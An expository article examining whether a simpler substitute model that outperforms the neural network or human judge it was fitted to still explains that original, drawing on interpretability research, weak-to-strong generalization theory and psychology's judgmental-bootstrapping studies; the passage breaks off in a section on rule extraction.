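# When a substitute model outperforms the original: is it still an explanation of it?

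## What a substitute model is, and why a better score means it disagrees with the original

A trained neural network consists of millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them why the network gives the answers it does. A common workaround is to build and study a second, simpler model that people can read. This model may be a list of if-then rules, a formula, or the network itself with most of its parts removed. Psychologists can also use this method on people, for example by fitting a formula to a doctor's diagnoses and treating it as an account of how the doctor decides.

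The simpler model usually performs a little worse than the network it stands in for, and researchers accept the loss in exchange for readability. Occasionally it performs better. It is then less clear whether the simpler model explains the network, because it does not describe the network on inputs where it is right and the network is wrong.

In a small example from *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 units to predict California house prices, using only the middle 80 percent of the income range. Eshbaugh then fitted a linear model (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant) to the network's predictions. The test covered the middle band and the two bands left out of training.

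| Income band | Fidelity of the linear copy | Network's error | Copy's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middle 80 percent | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10 percent | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10 percent | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The errors are root-mean-square errors, so lower is better. Fidelity here is the share of the variance in the network's predictions that the copy reproduces. The copy predicts prices better than the network in the highest band and clearly worse in the middle band, but its fidelity is about the same in both, so fidelity alone doesn't show which model predicts better.

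### Terms

The *original model* is the trained network or human judge whose behaviour someone wants to explain. The *substitute model* is a simpler or more readable model that they offer as the explanation or run in the original's place.

*Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes the most familiar way to make a substitute model, which is to record the original's outputs on a set of inputs and fit a readable model, such as a decision tree or linear model, to those outputs. The fit doesn't use the correct answers. Other substitutes keep or replace parts of the original network. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one task. They usually find it by *ablation*, which means removing a component, or overwriting its value, to see what changes. A *transcoder* is a sparse layer (few of its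 units are active at once) that researchers train to predict a network layer's output from that layer's input, and then use in its place for analysis. *Circuit Tracing*, from the AI company Anthropic, uses a transcoder that spans several layers to build what it calls a replacement model of a language model.

A substitute can be compared with its original on task loss, fidelity, and mechanistic faithfulness. *Task loss* is how far a model's outputs are from the correct answers in the data; a substitute "outperforms" its original when its task loss is lower. *Fidelity* is how closely the substitute's outputs match the original's, right or wrong. *Mechanistic faithfulness* is whether the substitute reaches its outputs by the same internal steps as the original. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) illustrates mechanistic faithfulness with sorting algorithms. One program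 may sort a list by swapping neighbours and another by splitting the list and merging the halves. They return identical lists, so fidelity is perfect, but a description of how one program works would be false for the other.

High fidelity therefore does not establish mechanistic faithfulness. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list among the field's open problems the possibility that a substitute contains features and circuits the original lacks. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states that an explanation drawn from a substitute is first of all an explanation of the substitute, and applies to the original only if the substitute is faithful.

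*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) points out that circuit researchers use "faithfulness" in two contradictory senses. Some require a circuit to capture everything the full model does on the task, including the parts that hurt performance, while others require only that it capture the parts that help. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) therefore uses two scores, one that rises with performance and one that is best at zero distance from the full model. The *faithfulness score* common in circuit research, which is the share of the original's task performance that a circuit keeps, reflects the second sense and can exceed 100 percent.

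Task loss has no obvious place in the evaluation of explanations. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorts the measures under seven desirable properties: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. Accuracy on the data is not among them, yet researchers often report a substitute's task performance as evidence in its favor, and they have a respectable reason.

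### The drop-in criterion

OpenAI researchers gave an early working definition of a substitute model while trying to turn a vision network into something like readable code. They wanted an interpretable network that could serve as a drop-in replacement for the original with no impact on final accuracy. They didn't require identical outputs, because rounding in computer arithmetic alone would make the outputs differ. The definition allows rounding weights and deleting those that make no difference to accuracy, but it was not meant to allow loose approximations.

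This criterion is a sensible guard against explanations that omit something important. If deleting half the network lowers accuracy by ten points, the deleted half was contributing to performance. But it is unclear how the criterion applies to gains. Read strictly, "no impact" would rule out a substitute that raised accuracy from 80 to 85 percent. If the criterion is only meant to catch losses, as it evidently is, the same substitute would pass.

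Comparing accuracy also has a weakness when the substitute scores the same as the original, because the two models can still disagree on many questions. If each is right on 80 questions out of 100, they may agree on as few as 60, since their mistakes may fall on entirely different questions. If their accuracy differs, they must disagree on at least some questions.

### Accuracy: the gap is at most the share of disagreements

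Suppose both models answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The original gets 80 right and the substitute gets 85. When they give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the gap comes entirely from questions on which they differ. It equals the number of those questions the substitute gets right minus the number the original gets right. The models must therefore disagree on at least five questions.

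There may be many more disagreements. At one extreme, the substitute keeps all 80 of the original's right answers and fixes five of its 20 mistakes, so they agree on 95 questions. At the other, the substitute fixes all 20 mistakes but makes 15 new ones, so they agree on only 65. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares the errors of neural networks and people, gives the general bounds: for accuracies p₁ and p₂, agreement is at most 1 − |p₁ − p₂| and at least |p₁ + p₂ − 1|.

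It is easy to read too much into agreement figures in this range, because two models with these accuracies would agree on 71 questions even if their errors were unrelated (68 that both get right and 3 that both get wrong). Cohen's kappa rescales agreement so that this chance level is 0 and perfect agreement is 1. Here it can reach only about 0.83, even in the best case of 95 agreements. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives a ceiling on kappa from the accuracy difference d alone, (1 − d)²/(1 + d²), which is 0.90 for a difference of five points.

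The two extremes have the same score but are very different explanations. In the first, the substitute is the original with a few errors repaired. In the second, it shares none of the original's mistakes, so anyone who used it to predict when the original will fail would be wrong every time. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at the individual answers.

The same arithmetic applies when researchers train one model on another's outputs. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels, in the hope that it will outperform the supervisor. The paper notes that if the student and supervisor agreed on every test input, their accuracy would be equal. Changing the training objective to encourage confident answers reduced agreement, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few settings, the student matched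 the true answers better than it matched the labels it had learned from.

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found both effects in image classifiers. When a network teaches another of the same design, the student fails to match its teacher and generalises better as a result. When the teacher is a large ensemble that still performs much better than the student, closer matching makes the student more accurate. Copying therefore helps as long as the original is the better model, and hurts after that. The link is looser in language models, where *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between teacher-student agreement and the student's performance.

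### Squared error: departures have to point towards the truth

For numerical predictions there is an exact version. Write y for the true value, f for the original's prediction and g for the substitute's, and let E stand for the average over inputs. Writing g − y as (g − f) + (f − y) and squaring gives

E(g − y)² = E(f − y)² + E(g − f)² + 2E[(g − f)(f − y)].

On the left is the substitute's task loss and the first term on the right is the original's. The second term, E(g − f)², is the substitute's infidelity. It is never negative, so every departure from the original carries a cost. Only the last term can pay for it, and it is negative only when the departures tend to go in the direction that would correct the original's errors. The substitute wins exactly when

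E[(g − f)(y − f)] > ½E(g − f)².

Suppose the original predicts 10 and the truth is 12, so its squared error is 4. A substitute that predicts 11 lowers the squared error to 1. One that predicts 14 moves in the right direction but too far, and its squared error is also 4. One that predicts 9 raises the squared error to 9. If the substitute's departures from the original are random with respect to the original's errors, the effects of moving toward and away from the truth cancel on average, and the substitute's mean squared error is higher than the original's by the mean squared difference between their predictions.

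The *residual*, here f − g, is the part of the original's behaviour that the substitute leaves out. Random damage to a model does not improve its score on average, so a gain is evidence about the residual. It means the residual contained enough of the original's error that leaving it out improved the score.

In the highest income band of the housing data, the copy's mean squared error is about 0.71 against the network's 0.86, so its departures from the network corrected more error than they introduced. On Eshbaugh's other real dataset, of medical insurance charges, the copy did worse than the network. It reproduced 92 percent of the variance in the network's predictions but explained only 67 percent of the variance in the true charges, against the network's 87 percent. The 8 percent it missed is too small to account for that loss by itself, so the departures must on balance have pointed away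 from the true charges.

How could a substitute fitted only to the original's outputs ever depart from them in the right direction? Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under two conditions it has to. Their setting is the strong student with a weak supervisor; in the present terms the supervisor is the original and the student is the substitute. The family from which the substitute comes must be convex, meaning that any blend of two members is also a member, as with linear models. It must also contain the true function. If g is then the family's best fit to f,

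E(g − y)² ≤ E(f − y)² − E(g − f)².

The gain is at least as large as the infidelity, which the paper calls the misfit. Since the truth y is in the family, so is every blend of g and y. If shifting g slightly towards y brought it closer to f, g would not have been the best fit to f. So the shift cannot bring g closer to f, which is exactly the condition needed for the inequality, much as the longest side of a triangle is the one opposite a right or obtuse angle.

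If the truth is simple and the original is the truth plus some complicated error, then fitting a simple model to the original removes part of the error. The theorem does not require the student to be the bigger model. Charikar and colleagues found that with few training samples a less expressive model produced the better representation of the data, and they argue that the less expressive model should then count as the strong one.

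These conditions are hard to meet. When the family only approximates the truth, the guarantee weakens by an error term that grows with the gap, and fitting to a finite sample adds more error. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) drops both conditions, but its guarantee depends on the student converging to a kind of average teacher. These results don't settle the housing case. In the middle band the copy scored worse than the original, so a straight line was evidently not close enough to the truth. The highest band lies outside the data on which Eshbaugh fitted either model, so the theorem does not apply there, and the network may simply have extrapolated worse than the line.

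### Probabilities: the same shift can help or hurt

Language models and most classifiers output probabilities, and their usual task loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The matching measure of infidelity is the *KL divergence*, which is how far one probability distribution is from another, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

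Say the possible answers are A and B and the correct one is A. The original gives A a probability of 0.6 and the substitute gives it 0.8. Task loss falls from 0.511 to 0.223 nats, a gain of 0.288. The KL divergence from original to substitute is

0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.105.

A substitute that gave A a probability of about 0.37 would also diverge from the original by 0.105 nats, but its task loss would be about 0.47 nats higher than the original's. The divergence measures only the size of the shift, regardless of which answer is correct.

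The expansion for squared error carries over. Let p and q be the probabilities that the original and the substitute give to each answer, and t the true probabilities (here 1 for A and 0 for B). Then

change in task loss = KL(p‖q) + Σ(t − p) ln(p/q),

where the sum runs over the possible answers. In the example this is 0.105 − 0.392, which gives the fall of 0.288 up to rounding. Again there is a cost for departing from the original, and again only a shift that follows the original's errors, t − p, can cover it.

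*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the earlier theorem to cross-entropy, but the student has to minimise the KL divergence with its own output in the first position, the reverse of ordinary training. Convexity is also a stronger assumption here, and the paper relaxes it by combining many output layers, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of layers grows.

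### Against the original's own outputs, nothing beats the original

Now suppose that the "correct" answers come from the original itself: for each input, someone samples an answer according to the original's probabilities. Then t = p, the second term in the expansion vanishes, and the change in loss is just KL(p‖q), which cannot be negative. Mulgund and Pabbaraju state the underlying identity, that cross-entropy equals KL divergence plus entropy, where entropy is the loss that the original's own uncertainty makes unavoidable. So on such answers

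expected loss of the substitute = entropy of the original + KL(p‖q).

With the numbers above, the original scores 0.673 nats on its own samples and the substitute scores 0.778. The substitute did better on the true answer, but here it does worse by 0.105 nats, which is its divergence from the original. No substitute can beat the original on this test except by luck in a small sample.

The answers have to be sampled from the original. If the tester always records the original's most probable answer instead, which is A here, the substitute wins again, with 0.223 against 0.511. It wins because it gives A a higher probability than the original does, so the test rewards overconfidence. Counting matching answers avoids this problem, because the original then matches itself 100 percent of the time and a substitute can at best tie.

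A simple way to separate fidelity from performance is therefore to score the substitute against what the original does, including its mistakes. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, do this for circuits in language models. They score each circuit by its KL divergence from the intact model and, on all but one of their tasks, also by how often it gives the intact model's answer on new prompts. On four tasks in pretrained language models, they compared pairs of equally large circuits from four automated search methods. In 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the lower divergence matched the intact model's answers less often. One reason is that a tiny shift in probability can change the answer when two answers are nearly tied, while a large shift can leave it unchanged when they are not. Another is that testing a circuit means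 overwriting the rest of the network, so the remaining parts run on inputs they would not normally receive.

### Three readings of a gain

A lower task loss shows that the substitute's outputs differ from the original's and that the differences tend to correct the original's errors, but it doesn't show why. The formulas above contain only outputs, so they hold equally whether the substitute shares all of the original's internal steps or none.

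The most favourable explanation of the better score is the *denoising interpretation*, which holds that the substitute keeps the original's real computation and drops only noise, such as a judge's lapses of attention or stray interactions between a network's components. Charikar and colleagues' theorem gives conditions under which the outputs would look as if this had happened. To show that it is also true of the computation, we would need evidence that what the substitute keeps is the original's own computation, and that what it drops is noise rather than a second method that happened to do badly on the test.

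Alternatively, fitting may have introduced a computation that the original doesn't use. Fitting rewards a substitute for matching outputs and for being simple, and a shortcut may do both better than the original's own procedure. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with a known mechanism, that cross-layer transcoders can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps and still match the model's behaviour. If the shortcut is also more reliable, the substitute scores higher than the original but misdescribes it.

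The remaining possibility is that the substitute explains the data and not the network. In the insurance example, Eshbaugh also fitted a linear model directly to the true charges, without using the network. It explained 78 percent of their variance, compared with 67 percent for the linear copy. It describes the charges better than the copy does, but no one would offer it as an explanation of a network that played no part in making it. A substitute fitted to the network can also move towards explaining the data instead if the people building it choose among candidates by task loss. Each correction they accept makes it a better description of the charges and, wherever the network was wrong, a worse description of the network.

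## A formula fitted to a clinician's judgments that diagnoses better than the clinician

The oldest well-studied case of a substitute outperforming its original comes from psychology. Psychologists fitted linear formulas to the judgments of clinicians and other experts, and many of the formulas predicted the truth better than the experts did. The fitting never used the correct answers, so the gain can't come from choosing the formula that scored best. Psychologists call replacing an expert with such a formula *judgmental bootstrapping*, which is unrelated to the statistical resampling method also called bootstrapping.

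### Twenty-nine clinicians and 861 patients

In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed judgments that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each clinician rated the test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. A profile consisted of 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a personality questionnaire. All the patients had a clear diagnosis, roughly half of psychosis and half of neurosis. Meehl had picked this task because clinicians believed that the difference between psychosis and neurosis lay in patterns among the scores, which a weighted sum would miss.

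For each clinician, Goldberg used linear regression to predict the clinician's ratings from the 11 scores. The resulting 11 weights make up the clinician's formula. Goldberg then correlated the ratings and the formula's outputs separately with the actual diagnoses. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 would mean none.

On average, the clinicians reached 0.28 and their formulas 0.31. For 25 of the 29 clinicians, the formula did better than the clinician, by at most 0.07. None of the other four beat their own formula by more than about 0.01. These differences are small, and the task is hard, since even the best weighted sum of the 11 scores, fitted directly to the diagnoses, reached only 0.46.

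The result held on new cases. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to half of the profiles and tested them on the other half, they were more accurate than the clinicians in 86 percent of the comparisons. When he fitted them to only a tenth of the profiles, they were still more accurate in 72 percent. In the hospital sample where the clinicians were most accurate, all 29 formulas outperformed their clinicians, with an average correlation of 0.48 for the formulas and 0.43 for the clinicians.

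Goldberg argued that the formula does better because clinicians are unreliable. Boredom, fatigue and distraction lead them to rate the same profile differently on different days, and this random error can only lower their accuracy. The formula keeps the clinician's strategy and applies it the same way every time. This is the denoising interpretation, which researchers applied to neural networks decades later.

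### The lens-model equation

Goldberg also worked out when the formula should win, using an equation from the psychologist Egon Brunswik's "lens model" of judgment. The model treats the judgment and the truth as two separate functions of the same inputs, which psychologists call cues. Fit one linear regression that predicts the judgments from the cues and another that predicts the truth from the same cues. The judge's accuracy is then

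r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²),

where

- r is the correlation between the judgments and the truth;
- G is the correlation between the outputs of the two regressions, so it measures how well the judge's weights match the best weights;
- Rₑ is the correlation between the truth and its own regression, so it measures how far a weighted sum of the cues can predict the truth at all;
- Rₛ is the correlation between the judgments and the regression fitted to them, which makes it the formula's fidelity to the judge;
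- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave over.

The equation follows from splitting the judgments and the truth each into a regression and a remainder. If both are scaled to a variance of 1, the regressions have standard deviations Rₛ and Rₑ, and the remainders have √(1 − Rₛ²) and √(1 − Rₑ²). A regression's remainder is uncorrelated with every weighted sum of its inputs, so neither remainder correlates with either regression. The correlation between the judgments and the truth is therefore the covariance of the two regressions plus the covariance of the two remainders, which are the two terms of the equation.

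The formula consists of the judge's regression without the remainder, so the second term disappears. Its covariance with the truth is G·Rₑ·Rₛ, and dividing by its standard deviation, Rₛ, leaves an accuracy of

G·Rₑ.

Replacing the judge with the formula therefore raises the first term, because Rₛ no longer reduces it, and removes the second.

Suppose G = 0.85, Rₑ = 0.7 and Rₛ = 0.8. The formula scores 0.85 × 0.7 = 0.595. If C = 0, the judge scores only 0.595 × 0.8 = 0.476. If C = 0.3, the second term adds 0.3 × 0.714 × 0.6 ≈ 0.129, so the judge scores about 0.605 and beats the formula. Their scores are equal when C is about 0.28. The formula is equally faithful to the judge in both cases, since Rₛ is 0.8 throughout, but the judge's residual contains information about the truth only in the second case.

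A value of C near zero does not show that the residual is random. Suppose a clinician always follows a mistaken rule, such as "if these two scores are both high, disregard the third". A linear formula cannot express the rule and omits most of it, which lowers Rₛ, just as fatigue would. If the omitted part is unrelated to the true diagnosis, C is zero and the formula diagnoses better than the clinician. It does better because it leaves out part of the clinician's reasoning, so it describes the clinician less well than a formula that included the mistake. This could easily have happened with the MMPI, because the clinicians believed in such patterns and Goldberg notes that later research failed to confirm them.

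### What the clinicians' formulas left out

Goldberg's averages for the 29 clinicians were G = 0.68, Rₑ = 0.46, Rₛ = 0.77 and C = 0.08. Perfect consistency alone would have raised the average correlation by about 0.07, but dropping the residual lowered it by about 0.05, leaving a net gain of just under 0.03. The residual therefore contained some valid judgment as well as errors. The formulas discarded both and were more accurate overall because the errors had lowered accuracy by more than the valid judgment had raised it.

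A second comparison in the same study supports this reading. Goldberg averaged all 29 clinicians' ratings of each profile and fitted a formula to the averages. Averaging cancels errors that the clinicians do not share, and Rₛ rose to 0.89. The averaged ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, but the formula fitted to them correlated only 0.33. C had risen to 0.13, so once averaging had removed much of the noise, the formula lost more accuracy by omitting valid nonlinear judgment than it gained by omitting the remaining noise. The averaged ratings were also more accurate than the typical individual clinician's formula. Averaging removes noise without assuming that everything valid in a judgment is linear, though it also blurs real differences between clinicians.

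Asking the same judge twice shows directly how much of a formula's residual is noise. *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) reports this test for two people who judged the intelligence of 100 others from nine pieces of information and repeated the task several days later. The first judge's two sets of ratings correlated 0.876. A linear formula correlated 0.948 with the ratings, the highest value possible given that inconsistency, so whatever it left out was noise. The second judge was about as consistent, at 0.836, but the formula correlated only 0.829 with the ratings. After correcting for inconsistency, Hoffman found that 17.7 percent of the variance was still unexplained. That part of the second judge's behaviour was repeatable, and a linear formula would have discarded it whether or not it made the judgments more accurate.

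### Later studies

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled lens-model results from 78 papers, covering 259 task environments (249 in the published 2008 version) and almost 320,000 individual judgments. In the 2007 version, the judgments correlated 0.55 with the truth on average, while the estimated correlation for formulas fitted to them, G·Rₑ, was 0.64. The average C, the correlation between what linear models leave unexplained in the judgments and in the truth, was only 0.05.

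That average probably understates what judges know beyond a linear rule. Many of the experimental papers did not report C, so Karelaia and Hogarth set it to zero, which they considered reasonable given how the experimenters had generated the data. About four fifths of the environments were laboratory tasks, often with two or three cues and a true rule invented by the experimenter. C averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. It was also higher when judges had to find the cues themselves (0.13) than when the experimenter supplied them (0.03), which suggests that judges were using information the researchers had not recorded. The residual then includes inputs that the formula never had. As the equation predicts, the formula's advantage shrank as C rose and as judges became more consistent. It was also smaller for judges with more expertise.

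A later meta-analysis, Kaufmann and Wittmann's *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (2016), covers 35 studies with 52 tasks and finds an average gain of 0.07. It leaves out studies in which judges received feedback or could learn, on the grounds that people seldom get feedback in real decisions. By their count the formula did better in 42 tasks, though they list a gain of 0.00 for six of the 52. The gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, with a confidence interval for experts from −0.07 to 0.10. When they corrected for measurement error in a slightly smaller set of studies, the overall gain rose to 0.23 and experts seemed to benefit more than novices, so the evidence on expertise is unsettled.

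The judges beat the formulas by the widest margins, 0.14 to 0.19, in a study where clinicians and students estimated people's IQ from Rorschach inkblot results. The judges may have known something that a weighted sum could not express. But each judge rated only 30 profiles of 10 scores, which is little data for fitting 10 weights. In four sets of weather forecasts, the judges and the formulas scored the same.

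### Random weights also beat the judge

Everything so far is compatible with Goldberg's explanation that the formula distils the judge's strategy. If that is why it outperforms the judge, the judge's weights should matter. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, points out that researchers had compared the formula only with the judge. To show that it captures valid expertise, they also needed to compare it with a formula whose weights had nothing to do with the judge. Both formulas apply their weights with perfect consistency, so any difference in accuracy would come from the weights themselves.

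Dawes and Corrigan had made this comparison in 1974. They standardised each variable, gave its weight the correct sign in advance, and drew the size of the weight at random. They built 10,000 such formulas for each of five tasks. The numbers below, from Dawes, are correlations with the true values.

| Task | Judges | Formulas fitted to the judges | Random weights, average | Equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
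| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of an ellipse from its size, shape and greyness | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

In Goldberg's data, the clinicians' own weights improve on random ones by 0.01. In all three student tasks, random weights do better than the judges' weights. The Illinois study has the largest gain in the table, from 0.33 to 0.50, and every judge there did worse than the formula fitted to them. Random weights produce all of that gain. Equal weights, which involve no judge, beat the fitted formulas on all five tasks.

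The last row is a useful check because the experimenters set the true values themselves, by multiplying the three properties in pairs and adding the products. That rule is not linear, but a simple sum still correlated 0.97 with the true values.

Weights matter so little because weighted sums of the same inputs give similar answers when their corresponding weights have the same signs. If X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate 0.80. When the inputs are positively correlated, as test scores often are, the correlation is higher. Dawes calls this a flat maximum, meaning that near the best weights, large changes in the weights barely change the output.

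So a formula fitted to a judge would usually beat the judge whether or not it had captured how much weight the judge gives each cue, which means that beating the judge isn't evidence that it captured those weights. The control is still consistent with part of Goldberg's explanation, because consistency alone is enough to produce the gain, which suggests that inconsistency made the judges less accurate. But it removes the reason for thinking that the gain comes from preserving the judge's own strategy.

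The random formulas also depend on human knowledge, because someone had to choose the variables and know whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes argues that this is where expertise lies. In one study, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated the overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features they coded did. Part of the accuracy of a substitute that uses such features comes from the clinician's perception, even if the substitute combines them in a way the clinician never did.

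A formula's accuracy also depends on the person who builds it. Dawes knew of only one published exception to the finding that such formulas outperform the people they are fitted to. In that study, by Libby, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right on 74 percent of firms and their formulas on 72 percent, and 77 percent of the officers beat their own formulas. Goldberg later rescaled the ratios, some of which had very lopsided distributions, and refitted the formulas to the same judgments. After that, 72 percent of the formulas beat their officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone, without any officer's judgment, was right on 80 percent of the firms.

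Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated the random-weight test on 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and then combined these into an overall rating. At a financial services company, the overall ratings correlated 0.17 with supervisors' later ratings of job performance, while formulas that gave the seven dimensions random positive weights averaged 0.18. In two samples from a food retailer, the psychologists' correlations were 0.16 and 0.13, and the random formulas averaged 0.34 and 0.24. Of the 10,000 random formulas tried in each sample, 77 percent beat the psychologists at the financial services company, and all of them did in both samples from the food retailer.

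Yu and Kuncel also drew new random weights for every candidate, which removed only the consistency. Average accuracy fell by about half, to 0.09, 0.16 and 0.12. At the retailer, that was about as accurate as the psychologists. The researchers had too few cases to analyse each psychologist separately, so some of the apparent inconsistency may be disagreement between psychologists who were each fairly consistent. A follow-up, *Testing the value of expert insight* (2022), found no sign that assessors usefully adapted their judgments to the organisation they were hiring for. Formulas fitted to the assessors' judgments beat the assessors in every organisation, and so did simple sums.

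### Agreement with a particular judge

A defender of the formula can reply that the right evidence is its fidelity to that particular clinician, not its gain in accuracy, and that there is no special reason to expect such fidelity from random weights. In Goldberg's data, fidelity, measured by Rₛ, was unrelated to the clinician's accuracy.

The reply is sound, but the flat maximum also makes it easy to overrate a formula's fidelity to the judge. Suppose that a judge weights two uncorrelated cues as X + 2Y, with enough random error that the right formula correlates 0.80 with the judgments. The wrong formula, 2X + Y, correlates 0.80 with the right one and so 0.64 with the judgments. A reader who saw only the 0.64 might think the wrong formula described the judge fairly well, although it reverses the importance of the two cues. A formula fitted to one clinician should therefore have to predict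 that clinician's ratings of new patients better than equal weights do, and better than formulas fitted to other clinicians. A high correlation with the clinician's judgments does not establish this, and whether the formula diagnoses better than the clinician is irrelevant.

Passing that test would still not show how the clinician thinks. Hoffman had made this point ten years before Goldberg's study, and called such formulas *paramorphic*, a term from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, that of calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures. Similarly, a formula may account for a judge's answers without showing how the judge reached them. Hoffman's example is a judge whose ratings fit X + Y. For positive values, X + Y equals the square root of X² + Y² + 2XY, so no set of ratings could show which calculation the judge performs.

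Real judges can be almost as ambiguous. One psychologist in Hoffman's paper judged sociability from eight personality scores and reported relying on extreme values and on pairs of scores acting together. A model Hoffman built from this description correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, while a plain weighted sum of the scores correlated 0.91. The psychologist may still have used the pairs, since a weighted sum can approximate many rules that are not weighted sums.

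Hoffman did not regard this as a defect. He thought a model should predict judgments and suggest further tests, and that it need not resemble anything that happens inside the judge. That aim is defensible for a formula that will substitute for a clinician, but it abandons mechanistic faithfulness.

Hoffman had little evidence about the process itself except what judges said. He asked the two judges of intelligence to divide 100 points among the nine pieces of information according to their importance. The second judge's points agreed well with the weights in the fitted formula, but the first judge's differed greatly on three of the nine, even though this was the judge whose ratings the formula predicted as well as their consistency allowed.

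## Rules, student networks and formulas extracted from a neural network

Goldberg attributed the success of his formulas to clinicians' inconsistency. That cannot be why a substitute beats a trained network, because the networks in this section always give the same output for the same input. Everything a substitute leaves out of such a network is repeatable behaviour, like the 17.7 percent that Hoffman found in the second judge of intelligence. If leaving it out improves the score, the "noise" must be a lasting feature of the network, such as a quirk it acquired from its particular training examples or its random starting weights.

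Networks are also easier to study than clinicians, because a researcher can query a network on as many inputs as fitting the substitute model requires, including invented ones.

### Growing a tree from a network's answers

A *global surrogate* is a substitute fitted to a model's outputs across a whole dataset, whereas a local surrogate describes the model only near one input. Researchers measure a global surrogate's fidelity on held-out inputs.

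*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, presented an early algorithm of this kind, TREPAN, in the mid-1990s. It builds a decision tree, a chart of questions about the input in which each answer leads to another question or to a final classification. TREPAN first replaces the correct labels of the training examples with the network's classifications. Ordinary tree-building algorithms run short of data as the tree gets deeper, because every question divides the remaining examples. TREPAN avoids this by generating new examples and using the network to classify them. It draws each feature's value from that feature's distribution in the training data, while keeping the example consistent with the answers already given on that branch. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, TREPAN used at least 1,000 examples to choose each question.

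The algorithm always extends the branch with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at that branch, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. It closes a branch once the network gives nearly all the inputs there the same answer, and it stops altogether at 15 questions.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks. The table also includes C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the correct labels. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, shows how often the network and the TREPAN tree would agree if their errors were unrelated. All figures are percentages.

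| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity | Agreement if errors were unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 | 72 |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 81 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 87 |
| Party of members of Congress | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 84 |

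No TREPAN tree outperformed its network, but all of them outperformed the C4.5 trees, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. Fidelity was high on heart disease and voting. On promoters, the tree matched the correct answers more often than it matched the network's answers, and its fidelity was only about five points higher than it would have been if the tree's errors were unrelated to the network's.

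A fidelity figure also depends on the inputs used to measure it. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) therefore defines the loss of fidelity as the average squared difference between the two models' outputs over a stated distribution of inputs, which may differ from the distribution used for fitting. The two distributions differ for TREPAN because Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on real test cases, but the algorithm uses invented examples for fitting. It draws each feature of these examples separately, so they can combine values that never occur together in real cases.

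### Extracting rules "using" a network or "for" a network

By 2004 several groups had reported extracted rules that generalised better than the networks they came from. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, argued that researchers had confused two projects. Rule extraction *using* neural networks aims at accurate, readable rules, and the network is only a tool for finding them. Rule extraction *for* neural networks aims to show how a particular trained network works. Researchers usually required extracted rules to meet four criteria at once: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Zhou proposed dropping fidelity when the aim is accurate rules, and dropping accuracy when the aim is to understand the network.

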